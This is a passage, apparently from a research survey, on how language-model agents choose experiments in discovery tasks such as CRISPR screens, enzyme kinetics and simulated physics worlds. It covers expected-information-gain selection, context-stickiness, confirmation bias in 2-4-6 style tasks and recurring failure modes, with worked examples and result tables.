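| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 14% |

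All five models scored higher with the labels, but they kept most of their advantage over random choice without them. The published scores have no error bars and all come from the same 20 screens, so the evidence for any single model is weak. The labels may also have improved the choices of Kimi-K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 more than their scores show. Both often returned fewer than 100 genes, which lowers the score, and they apparently did so more often when they saw the labels.

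The language models did not use all the information in the results. Edwards and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes based on the results so far, and the labels helped it much more than they helped the language models. In one screen, giving the network the labels for the first 300 genes raised the number of hits in its next batch from 7 to 11.

### Staying close to earlier experiments

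An agent can also respond unhelpfully to its history. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven problems in chemistry and biology. In one problem, each experiment combines a base, a ligand, a solvent, a concentration and a temperature, and the agent looks for the combination with the best result.

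The models kept choosing combinations similar to those already in their prompts, a tendency that Akke and colleagues call "context-stickiness". Models that reasoned before answering stayed closer to their earlier experiments than all but one of the statistical methods tested. The exception was a method that changes a single component of the best combination so far. 92% of these models' written reasoning mentioned exploring, but the strength of the stated intent to explore had little or no relation to how new the choices were.

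One possible explanation is that the models clung to what they believed before the first experiment. To check this, Akke and colleagues had another language model estimate the agent's beliefs from its written reasoning, then measured whether those beliefs moved too much or too little. For a single belief with probability p, the usual measure is

excess movement = sum of (changes in p)² − fall in p(1 − p)

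Suppose an agent starts 50% sure that a ligand is the best one, jumps to 90% after a good result, then drops back to 60% after a mediocre one. The squared changes add up to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If p is the agent's probability, p(1 − p) has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24, so the excess is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. Over many runs, the average excess is zero for an agent that updates correctly and negative for one that clings to its first beliefs. The models had positive averages, so they overreacted to new results, especially the first batch.

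Akke and colleagues then removed the history from the prompt of an agent that could still consult a statistical model fitted to all the results. The agent chose more uncertain combinations, and its choices matched its stated intentions better. This is good evidence that the history kept the agent close to earlier experiments. But performance did not clearly change, perhaps because staying close to a good result is sensible in some of these problems.

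They suggest that this behaviour could explain why shuffling made no difference in 2025. Shuffling leaves the same genes in the prompt, so an agent that stays close to what it has already tested will make much the same choices. But such an agent is still ignoring the results. If it instead stayed close to its successes, or overreacted to each new result, shuffling should have made its choices worse. Context-stickiness therefore doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was learning from its results.

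### Why the studies disagree

How much an agent benefits from seeing true results depends partly on the model's generation. With the same task and prompts, true results increased the number of hits by 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with no results. But Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than both, gained only 9% on the CRISPR screens, so the task or the prompt must matter too.

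Strong background knowledge probably explains some of that difference. Edwards and colleagues deliberately chose screens whose hits a language model could partly predict from the description. Even without labels, Claude Opus 4.8 found hits at 3.6 times the random rate, compared with 1.9 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Cell Painting. The screens are published, so a model may also remember some of the hits, which would leave it less to learn. But background knowledge doesn't explain the 2025 result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting advantage was about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

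Hits in the Cell Painting data often belong to the same group of proteins, so finding one helps identify others. Results raised the number of hits from 17.0 to 43.1 on the feature where they helped most, but only from 17.3 to 21.2 on another. The prompts also differed. Wainrib and colleagues gave their agent hints drawn from the results, whereas the example prompt from Edwards and colleagues includes the instruction "Use only your knowledge of biology". A model that followed this literally would ignore the labels.

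The 2025 runs also had five rounds instead of ten. On Cell Painting, the benefit of seeing results grew as the rounds went on, so the shorter runs may have hidden a small benefit. Run length can't be the whole explanation, because on IL2 the Gaussian process found far more hits than the agents in the same five rounds.

The studies differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed. The most useful next step would be to run old and new models on the same datasets with the same prompt, using true, shuffled and withheld results. Five of the 20 CRISPR screens come from the publications behind the IL2 and Carnevale datasets, so scoring those five separately would be an easy start. For now, the most likely explanation is that older models made little use of results in these searches, while how much newer ones use them depends heavily on the task and the prompt.

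### Using the test in a hidden-law world

Shuffling the results an agent sees in a hidden-law world will make its final answer worse even if it follows a fixed plan, because it has to draw its conclusion from false data. A worse answer therefore doesn't by itself show that results affected the agent's choice of experiments. To test this, the evaluator should take the experiments the agent chose after seeing shuffled results, obtain their true results, and give both to a fresh copy of the agent. If this copy does as well as one given the experiments and results from a normal run, the results probably made little difference to the quality of the agent's choices.

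Shuffled physical measurements can also look absurd, such as a stronger pull at a distance of 5 than at 1, and the agent may start checking for a broken instrument. A more believable control is to show the agent results from a different law, such as a pull that weakens as 1/d² instead of 1/d^1.5.

The evaluator should first check that adapting to results helps in that world. Suppose the world follows one of 64 equally likely laws and the experiments have no noise. If six yes-or-no experiments give a different pattern of answers for each law, an agent can choose all six in advance and still identify the law in the fewest possible experiments. Where the best next experiment depends on earlier results, a good experimenter has to respond to them.

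But an agent can respond to results and still choose its next experiment badly. If a surprising reading leads it to repeat a measurement for which the remaining laws all make the same prediction, it learns almost nothing about which law is right. This weakness can be hard to notice when the task is to find hits, because testing close relatives of a known hit often finds more hits, even when it reveals little about why they are hits.

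## Comparing with experimenters that calculate their next experiment

A program that calculates which experiment to run next gives an evaluator a stronger comparison than random choice. The calculation requires a list of possible laws, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't have. Several recent agents get around this by having a language model supply the list. They repeat four steps:

1. The language model reads the results so far and proposes several candidate laws.
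2. A statistical procedure fits the constants in each law and gives the law a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one on the list.
3. A program works out what each law predicts for the possible experiments. It picks the experiment on which the laws disagree most, or the one with the highest expected information gain (EIG), the average amount by which a result should reduce uncertainty.
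4. The agent runs the experiment and updates the weights, and the language model can then propose more laws.

The weights have to penalise complicated laws, because a law with many constants can fit almost anything. For enzyme reactions, Murphy's Model Discovery Agent uses a standard approximation that, for each constant in a law, divides the law's weight by the square root of the number of results. With 15 results, an extra constant cuts a law's weight to about a quarter unless it improves the fit.

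### One step with two candidate laws

Suppose an enzyme reaction speeds up as the concentration c of its starting material rises. The language model proposes a saturating law, rate = 10c / (1 + c), and a square-root law, rate = 5√c. The only reading so far is 5.1 at c = 1, where both laws predict 5, so each has a weight of 50%. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| c | Saturating law | Square-root law | Disagreement | EIG (bits) |
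|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 0.99 |

The disagreement score is the weighted variance of the predictions, divided by the variance of the noise:

disagreement = Σ w (μ − μ̄)² / σ²

The sum is over the laws, each of which has a weight w and a prediction μ. The weighted average prediction is μ̄, and the standard deviation of the noise is σ. At c = 9, the average prediction is 12 and each law's prediction is 3 away from it, so the score is 9.

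The program measures at c = 9 and gets 14. This reading is five standard deviations from the saturating law's prediction and one from the square-root law's. It is more than 100,000 times as likely under the square-root law, which now has nearly all the weight.

### When disagreement and EIG pick different experiments

With two laws and the same noise everywhere, disagreement and EIG always rank experiments in the same order. Murphy prefers disagreement because it is quick to calculate. Estimating EIG takes many simulated results, and random error in the estimates makes it harder to search for the best settings.

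With three or more laws, the scores can differ. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely and the noise again has a standard deviation of 1.

| Predictions of A, B and C | Disagreement | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 30 | 200 | 0.92 |
| 0, 10 and 20 | 67 | 1.58 |

A program that maximises disagreement will run the top experiment because C's prediction is so far from the others, but the result can't separate A from B. The bottom experiment will almost certainly identify the right law.

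The scores can also differ when the noise varies. In the enzyme worlds, the noise is 1% of the reading, but the disagreement score Murphy uses there leaves it out. Suppose two laws predict rates of 100 and 102 in one experiment, and 1 and 1.5 in another. Murphy's score ranks the first experiment higher because its gap is larger. But that gap is only about twice the noise, and the gap in the second experiment is more than 30 times the noise, so the second experiment is better.

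Choosing experiments by how much the laws disagree also leaves out uncertainty about the constants within each law. For one simulated diabetes patient, a single law had 99.8% of the weight after six experiments. Any further experiment chosen this way would have tested the laws that shared the remaining 0.2%, even if the leading law's constants were still uncertain.

Bayesian Model Discovery, the agent that Yuh and colleagues developed, therefore adds two quantities together:

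joint EIG = information about which law is right + information about its constants

They compared this with using either part alone, with random choice, and with a measure of how much an experiment should improve predictions for chosen test cases. The same program fitted and weighted the laws each time. The table shows the final prediction errors in an early set of runs, with the error for random choice set to 1.

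| How the program chose experiments | Enzyme reactions | BoxingGym | DiscoverPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint EIG | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| EIG about the law only | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| EIG about the constants only | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Information about test predictions | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Joint EIG did best on all three benchmarks, though on BoxingGym it barely beat EIG for the law alone. Murphy got poor results in the signal environment when he included constants, but those results don't necessarily conflict with this, because he used a rougher approximation and Yuh and colleagues didn't test that environment.

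Despite the 400-fold improvement on DiscoverPhysics, both versions would usually have passed the prediction test. The typical error with random experiments was already 0.00004, well below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.1.

### Better experiments or better analysis?

These agents often beat plain language models by a wide margin, but most of the comparisons change both the experiments and the analysis. Box's Apprentice, the model-building agent in BoxingGym, is an early example. At each step, a language model writes one statistical model of the world and a program fits it to the data. The language model then reads the fitted model and a critique of its errors, and chooses where to measure next itself. Gandhi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding the statistical model. With only one model, the agent can't choose experiments for which rival models make different predictions.

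Murphy rebuilt Box's Apprentice with Claude Opus 4.7 and compared it with his own agent in five BoxingGym environments. His agent's error was lower by orders of magnitude in the infection environment, but the two tied in the delayed rewards environment, where both predicted almost perfectly. In the infection and falcon environments, the Apprentice also predicted worse than a plain language model that used experiments chosen by Murphy's agent, so the Apprentice may have run worse experiments, analysed them worse, or both.

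Murphy did test experiment selection separately on the enzyme reactions. His agent did three runs on each of 12 reactions, starting each run with three results and adding 12 experiments. He compared random experiments with ones chosen by disagreement, and repeated the comparison with two ways of fitting and weighting the laws.

| Analysis | Error with calculated experiments, as a share of the error with random ones | 95% interval |
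|---|---|---|
| One best value for each constant | 31% | 13–70% |
| Many possible values for each constant | 13% | 6–29% |

This is good evidence that calculated experiments were better than randomly chosen ones. The analysis mattered too. When both versions calculated their experiments, the one that used a single best value for each constant had a third as much error as the other. Part of that gap may come from differences in the experiments, because each version chose its own.

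Yuh and colleagues' results also suggest that selection and analysis both matter, and that their relative importance depends on the benchmark. On enzyme reactions, joint EIG halved the error compared with random experiments. In a separate test with fixed random data, replacing Claude Opus 5.5's direct predictions with a numerical analysis cut the error by a factor of 2.9. On BoxingGym, selection cut the error by a factor of 5.6 and analysis by a factor of 1.5. These factors come from different sets of runs, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

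Calculated experiments can matter much less when readings are exact, as Mandve and Fernando's noise-free NewtonBench runs suggest.

### The comparisons with LLM-AutoSciLab

Murphy uses LLM-AutoSciLab for comparison, and so do Yuh and colleagues. It also chooses experiments where laws proposed by a language model disagree, but it fits equations by regression and doesn't weight them by probability.

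With 25 experiments on each enzyme reaction, Murphy's agent passed 78% of 171 runs and LLM-AutoSciLab passed 16%. That gap can't be attributed to better experiments, because Murphy's agent analyses data differently and starts with nine standard rate laws, which are exactly right for nine of the 57 reactions.

Murphy also found a flaw in how LLM-AutoSciLab picked its final equation. It scored some equations on the data used to fit them and others on held-out data, which favoured complicated equations that fitted the noise. Correcting this cut LLM-AutoSciLab's error about ninefold at a budget of ten, without any change to how it chose experiments. An evaluator who saw only the scores from before and after the fix could easily have attributed the improvement to better experiment choices.

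Yuh and colleagues found that LLM-AutoSciLab recovered no exact laws on NewtonBench, BoxingGym or DiscoverPhysics, while their own agent recovered some on all three. This comparison has the same problem, since their agent differs from LLM-AutoSciLab both in how it selects experiments and in how it analyzes the results. LLM-AutoSciLab also stopped early in five of its 27 NewtonBench runs, after 12 to 20 of a possible 34 observations.

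### When the right law isn't on the list

All these calculations assume that one of the candidate laws is right. Suppose that in the enzyme example too much starting material slows the reaction, and the true law is rate = 50c / (9 + c²). The rate is then 5 at c = 1, 8 at c = 4 and 5 at c = 9. The program measures at c = 9, as before, and gets 5.

The saturating law had predicted 9 and the square-root law 15. Both predictions are poor, but the square-root law's is far worse, so the saturating law gets nearly all the weight. The calculated EIG about which law is right is now close to zero for every experiment, although another reading at c = 9 or c = 4 would be very useful.

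Refitting the constants can hide the failure completely. With constants that make the reaction reach a maximum rate of 5 at very low concentrations, the saturating law fits both readings but is badly wrong at c = 4.

A missing variable causes a different problem. If the rate depends on temperature but no candidate law includes temperature, changing it has no effect on either score, so the program would vary it only by accident.

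In Murphy's enzyme worlds, a version of his agent limited to the nine standard laws passed every run on the nine reactions that follow them. On the other 48 reactions, letting the language model propose laws raised the pass rate by 40 percentage points after 15 experiments. This shows that missing the right law lowers the pass rate, but not how much of the difference came from poor experiments, because an agent without the right law would fail even with perfect data.

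In an early test, Yuh and colleagues recorded how many rounds the language model took to first propose the right kind of law for one enzyme reaction. It took 7, 9 and 18 rounds in three runs with experiments chosen by EIG, and 5, 7 and 9 rounds in three runs with random experiments. Three runs of each kind are too few to show that random experiments were better, but there is no sign that choosing experiments by EIG helped the model propose the law sooner.

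In all six runs, the right kind of law had more than 99.9999% of the weight as soon as it joined the list. The agent had probably already collected much of the evidence it needed before the language model proposed that kind of law.

Both agents try to notice when their list is inadequate. Murphy's agent requests new laws when the median error of the leading law is too large, so one very surprising result may not trigger a request, even if it is the best clue the agent has.

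One of Murphy's example runs shows that such an agent can be very confident while working from the wrong list. After eight observations, the agent cut its list from 14 laws to six, which it does only when one law has more than 90% of the weight and a typical error of at most 5%. At the 15th observation, a poor fit led it to request more laws. It switched to one of the new ones, and its prediction error fell sharply.

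Yuh and colleagues' agent requests three new laws every round, however well the current ones fit. The language model is given the weights of the existing laws and their errors, and every five rounds it can bring back up to two discarded laws. On enzyme reactions and DiscoverPhysics, the final error was highest when the language model was given neither the weights nor the errors. This feedback helps because a pattern in the errors, such as readings that are too low at every high concentration, can suggest the form of the missing law.

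### Learning from practice instead

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* improves an agent's experiments through practice. One language model attempts a batch of tasks, and another compares the successes with the failures and writes lessons for later attempts. One lesson from a catapult puzzle was that drop height mainly determines how far the object travels, and that the agent should start low and narrow down the height by repeated halving.

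*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* introduces Interphyre, a set of simulated physics puzzles that includes the catapult. On Interphyre's two hardest levels, success without the lessons was close to zero. With the lessons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83% and 96%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 100% and 76%. Lessons from easier levels also raised success on the catapult level from 11% to 44%, without any practice on that level. Across games, reasoning problems and DiscoverPhysics, the method gave the best results in nine of ten combinations of task and model.

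These success rates don't separate better experiments from better analysis, because the agent reads the same lessons both when it experiments and when it decides on its answer. An evaluator could separate them by giving a practised agent's experimental results to a fresh copy without the lessons. Interphyre is also weak evidence of how well agents discover laws, since its puzzles mostly require finding the right settings under familiar physics.

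### Choosing a fair comparison

A program that starts with the true law among its candidate laws shows roughly how few experiments a world requires, but it is an unfair standard for an agent that must also think of the law. A fairer comparison keeps the agent's own candidate laws and final analysis, but has the program calculate which experiments to run.

Suppose an agent solves 40% of worlds when it chooses its own experiments and 60% when a program uses the agent's list of candidate laws to choose them. Then the agent chooses experiments poorly, and better hypotheses wouldn't fix that. If both figures are 40%, the agent may be choosing well, or its list may be so poor that the program's calculation can't help.

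Calculated experiments may not be the best for every agent. When Murphy had a language model predict enzyme reaction rates directly from data, it did slightly better with experiments it had chosen itself than with those his agent had calculated. The calculated experiments were good for telling explicit laws apart, but the language model wasn't fitting any. It may have done better with examples closer to the cases it had to predict.

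## How language-model agents go wrong when choosing experiments

Comparing an agent with a program that calculates which experiments to run can show that the agent chooses badly, but not why. To find out why, an evaluator has to review what the agent wrote and did in each round. Researchers who have done this describe six recurring failures: agents test only what their favourite law predicts, probe too narrow a range, change several variables at once, dismiss anomalies as noise, stop too early, or never think of the right kind of law.

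### Why 50 runs in DiscoverPhysics failed

The most detailed analysis comes from Wiemann and colleagues, who examined the 30 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 by GPT-5.5 that failed the prediction test on the published worlds. Because a transcript can be more than 10,000 lines long, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the true law and had it summarise each transcript and describe the key mistake. It then used the summaries to assign each run one main cause from a list of seven.

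| What the agent failed to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Simulate close approaches between particles reliably | 2 | 8 |
| Design experiments that discriminate between hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matched its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Tell a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
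| Know when to keep experimenting | 3 | 0 |

Besides missing the right kind of law, GPT-5.5 often failed because its numerical code was fragile. The difference between the models in experimental design is suggestive but not conclusive. If both models were equally prone to design failures, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, and the runs come from only 11 worlds.

Of the 50 failures Wiemann and colleagues counted, 15 came from missing the right kind of law, 15 from numerical or coding errors, and 12 from poor experiments or stopping too soon. These counts don't support the claim in their discussion that insufficient experimentation is the primary cause of failure. The causes overlap, though, since an agent that hasn't thought of hidden particles won't look for them.

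The counts are only a rough guide, because one of the two models being studied did the classifying. Wiemann and colleagues have published the output for every run, so anyone can check the labels or repeat the classification with another model.

### Testing only what the favoured law predicts

The classic test of this habit is the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to find out what it was. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10 and 12 gets a yes, but would get one under either rule. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. Their ratio of tests that broke their current guess to tests that fitted it averaged 1.79, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

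In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this task on eleven language models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without a reasoning mode. Each session starts with a triple that fits the hidden rule. The model then alternates between guessing the rule and testing a new triple, and gets a yes or no after each of 45 tests. The 16 hidden rules come in groups of four, and each starting triple fits every rule in its group. For example, (79, 43, 31) fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "never increasing", so the model has to use its tests to find out which rule applies.

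To measure the habit, they turned each stated guess into a short program and used it to check the next test:

I:C = tests that break the current guess / tests that fit it

All eleven models scored below 1, meaning they ran more tests that fitted their guess (compatible, C) than tests that did not (incompatible, I). In one example session, the starting triple is (12, −36, −36) and the hidden rule is "all even". The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal, tests two triples that fit this guess, (2, 4, 4) and (4, 6, 6), gets a yes both times and keeps its guess.

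Jhaveri and colleagues also tried a prompt called Think-in-Opposites, which psychologists had developed for people. It tells the model to pick one feature of the previous example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Success, plain prompt | I:C | Success, Think-in-Opposites | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 0.17 |
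| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning mode | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 0.54 |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 0.75 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o found the right rule only when its first guess, made before any testing, was correct. This was true even under generous scoring, which counted a session as a success if any of the model's guesses was right.

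Across models and prompts, a higher I:C was associated with a higher success rate, but I:C is a poor measure for ranking models. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its I:C from 0.50 to 0.14.

### When a confirming test can refute the guess

In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected to Wason's interpretation, arguing that a test that fits the current guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Suppose the starting triple is again (12, −36, −36) and the hidden rule is "all even".

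| Guess | Test | Does the test fit the guess? | Answer | Is the guess refuted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third equal | (4, 6, 6) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second and third equal | (2, 4, 6) | No | Yes | Yes |
| At least one even | (3, 4, 7) | Yes | No | Yes |
| At least one even | (3, 5, 7) | No | No | No |

An agent that guesses "at least one even" should test triples that fit its guess. If it tests only triples of odd numbers, it will get a high I:C and never discover its mistake.

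Jhaveri and colleagues mention the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. That is only partly true, because just nine of the 200 integers in the allowed range satisfy the rule "all cube numbers". A better defence of the measure is that a model often guesses a rule that combines every pattern it sees, such as "three descending primes" for (79, 43, 31). That guess is narrower than all four rules in the group, so any test that fits it will get a yes.

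In a hidden-law world, an evaluator can check whether an agent's experiments test its current law or only confirm it. For each experiment, the evaluator compares the result the agent's law predicts with the result predicted by the strongest rival that still fits the data. If the two predictions differ by less than the noise in round after round, the agent is only confirming what it believes.

### Prompts and training that reduce the habit

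Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those averages cover only the six models that reason before answering, and they combine Think-in-Opposites with a second prompt, Dual-Goal, which asks the model to find two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. For the five models without a reasoning mode, Think-in-Opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it from 19% to 13%.

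Some of the improvement may have little to do with looking for refutations. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rate rose by nine percentage points while its I:C barely changed. The prompt also includes an instruction to focus on one feature at a time, which is good advice in itself.

Training can build in the same behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests that Qwen3-32B had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and Qwen3-8B's success rate nearly tripled without any special prompt. Qwen3 models trained on tests they had proposed themselves under Think-in-Opposites also improved at a text version of the blicket task, though less than when given the prompt for that task directly.

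### Probing too narrow a range

Claude Opus 4.7's successful and failed runs in the Oscillator world, described earlier, had the same setup except for the random seed. They diverged after the first round. The hidden force in this world is proportional to cos(πt/2), so it repeats every four units of time.

| Round | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries a range of positions and times, and notices that the probes' velocities oscillate | Tries a range of positions and times, and guesses a steady 1/r force |
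| 2 | Measures at much longer times | Measures at very short times |
| 3 | Concludes that the force depends on time and requests a fit | Requests a fit, which fails with an error |
| 4 | Checks the fit and submits the right law | Measures at even shorter times |
| 5 | | Submits the 1/r law |

At short times the two laws are nearly impossible to tell apart. Suppose a probe starts at rest and doesn't move far enough for the change in distance to matter. After half a unit of time, it has moved only 5% less than it would under a steady force, a difference that noise can easily hide. After four units it is back where it started, whereas under a steady force it would be 64 times as far from its starting point as it would have been after half a unit.

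Measuring from too far away can cause the same problem. The Three species world has 30 fixed bodies whose pulls have relative strengths of 1, 3 and −2 (negative means repulsion). If there are ten of each, the total pull on a distant probe is 10 + 30 − 20 = 20, the same as from 30 identical bodies of strength 2/3. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both measured the combined pull from far away, but neither released a probe close to a single isolated body, where the difference would have been obvious.

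The seven-way table has no separate row for this failure. An evaluator can spot it by comparing the smallest and largest values the agent tried for each setting with that setting's limits in the simulated world. A range that shrinks from round to round is a particularly bad sign if the agent hasn't yet tested its law at the extremes.

### Changing several variables at once

In the world called gravity, the acceleration of a probe is proportional to p₁ / (p₂r), where p₁ is the strength of the source, p₂ is the probe's inertia and r is the distance. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 never changed p₂ while keeping p₁ and r fixed. It concluded that p₂ had no effect and left it out of the law it submitted.

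Suppose an agent raises p₁ from 1 to 4 and p₂ from 1 to 2 in the same experiment, and the acceleration doubles. This fits the true law, in which acceleration is proportional to p₁/p₂, because 4/2 = 2. It also fits a law in which acceleration is proportional to the square root of p₁ and doesn't depend on p₂. Changing p₂ alone would show which law is right.

Evaluators shouldn't mark down every experiment that changes several settings at once. An agent that already knows the form of the law can fit several constants together from such data, often with fewer experiments. A fairer check is to fit the agent's data with and without the doubtful variable in the law. If both versions fit equally well, the agent had no basis for including or excluding the variable. Wiemann and colleagues describe this failure in only one run, so its frequency is unknown.

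### Dismissing an anomaly as noise

In one run in the Dark matter world, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible bodies could explain, but attributed the excess to noise and to the chaotic motion that follows close encounters. In two runs in the Three species world, an agent worked out from the data that the bodies had different strengths, then discarded the idea as overfitting. Failures of this kind account for four of Claude Opus 4.7's 30 failed runs and none of GPT-5.5's.

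Repeating the experiment is a simple way to test whether noise is to blame. DiscoverPhysics adds noise only to the readings, so a probe released ten times from the same position follows the same path each time, and averaging the ten readings cuts the noise by a factor of about three. If the excess is still there, it's real. Claude Opus 4.7 planned to average repeated runs in the noisy Ether world after two identical experiments gave very different positions.

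Agents can also ignore evidence from their own tools that their law is wrong. In one run in the Three species world, GPT-5.5 had four fits in a row stall at an error of about 13, but it didn't try a different kind of law. An evaluator can look for both problems by calculating how far each reading is from the current law's prediction, in units of the noise. A reading more than about four units away calls for a new experiment or a new hypothesis, and the evaluator can check the transcript to see whether the agent tried either.

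### How often agents ignore evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in traces, the written records of what an agent thought and did. The tasks came from eight domains. Some involve identifying the ions in a simulated solution or finding the layout of a hidden resistor network, while others, such as running a molecular simulation, mostly require following a procedure. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model gpt-oss-120b.

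Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on each other. A program then searched for patterns in the links.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers a result and doesn't use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and doesn't test it | 53% |
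| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| The agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored a result, not the share of results ignored. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those where the agent's first idea was right and nothing refuted it, so it doesn't mean that agents ignore three refutations out of four.

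The rate of unused evidence was highest in the procedural domains, at 82%, and lowest in the domains that require testing hypotheses, at 60%. Many results in the procedural domains may have needed no response. The 60% is more worrying because agents in those domains have to use their evidence to get the answer. The labels depend on what the agent wrote, so an agent that revised its hypothesis without writing that down would be labelled as never having updated. On 25 traces that people also labelled, the labelling model agreed with them 95.7% of the time.

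Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses can't fix these problems. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability explained 41.4% of the explainable variation in success, and the harness explained 1.5%. But they compared only two harnesses, which differed mainly in how the agent formatted its requests. Their result is therefore weak evidence about harnesses that change how an agent reasons or that calculate its experiments for it.

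They also replayed the first one or two steps of a successful run, then let the agent continue. This helped in procedural domains. When identifying ions and molecules, agents improved only if the replay left them just the last step or two, so a bad start wasn't their only problem.

### Stopping early

In another Oscillator run, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a steady force after two of its 16 rounds. In a Fractional gravity run, it submitted its law in round five even though it had calculated that a constant should be 0.159 and its fit gave 0.060. Stopping too soon was the main cause of three of Claude Opus 4.7's 30 failures and none of GPT-5.5's.

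The same habit shows up in NewtonBench, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without code tools used about three of their ten rounds on average, although the instructions told them to make the most of all ten. NewtonBench also found that giving agents a Python interpreter helped weak models but slightly harmed strong ones.

| Model | Right formulas without code | With code | Experiments without code | With code |
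|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.9% | 69.6% | 30 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 62.0% | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 44.7% | 22 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 37.6% | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 16.1% | 82 | 31 |

One explanation is that weak models use code for arithmetic they can't do themselves, while strong models use it to fit curves and then stop at a formula that is good enough. In one run without code, Gemini 2.5 Flash observed that doubling a quantity multiplied the heat by 5.7, worked out that this meant a power of about 2.5, and found the right law. A model with a fitting program may be more likely to refine the formula it already has.

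To check this, Zheng and colleagues counted words in the models' reasoning that suggest exploring, such as "alternatively", and words that suggest refining, such as "confirm". The share of exploring words dropped sharply for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was allowed to run code even once. It stayed about the same for Qwen3-235B, which did better with code.

Zheng and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced 40% less text when it had code, so another possible explanation is that it thought less. Running fewer experiments can't be the whole problem, because GPT-4.1 ran far fewer with code and was right three times as often. The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are only about three points, so the finding depends mainly on the smaller models.

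An agent that has found the right law should stop, so an unused budget alone doesn't show that it stopped too early. An evaluator can save the submitted answer, make the agent use its remaining rounds and see whether its answer changes. If the extra rounds often turn wrong answers into right ones, the agent has been stopping too soon.

### Never considering the right kind of law

This is the most common cause in the analysis by Wiemann and colleagues, and it was a factor in all four worlds where both models failed every time. In the Dark matter world, neither model proposed invisible bodies in any run. Claude Opus 4.7 made the visible ones pull harder to compensate, while GPT-5.5 added a force that pulls everything towards the centre, or assumed that the visible bodies followed set orbits.

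The count of 15 is less reliable than it looks. Wiemann and colleagues had the same model classify the same 50 runs again, this time by the stage at which the reasoning went wrong. In only eight failures was the problem that the agent had never considered the right class of hypothesis. In many of the other failures, the agent presumably had some evidence for the right kind of law but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

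An evaluator can't tell from the final answers alone whether an agent missed a hypothesis or rejected it. In the Three species world, all ten submitted laws gave every body the same strength, but the transcripts show that two agents had considered that strength might vary between bodies and rejected the idea. Those two needed better judgement about noise, whereas an agent that never had the idea needed a wider range of hypotheses.

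To check whether an agent failed because it never considered the right kind of law, the simplest method is to search its transcript for any mention of one. If there is none, the evaluator can run the world again and give the agent a list of possible kinds of law that includes the right one. If the agent then designs a good experiment and succeeds, it failed the first time because it lacked the right hypothesis. If it still fails, it has some other problem, perhaps in how it chooses experiments.

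### Which failures newer models still show

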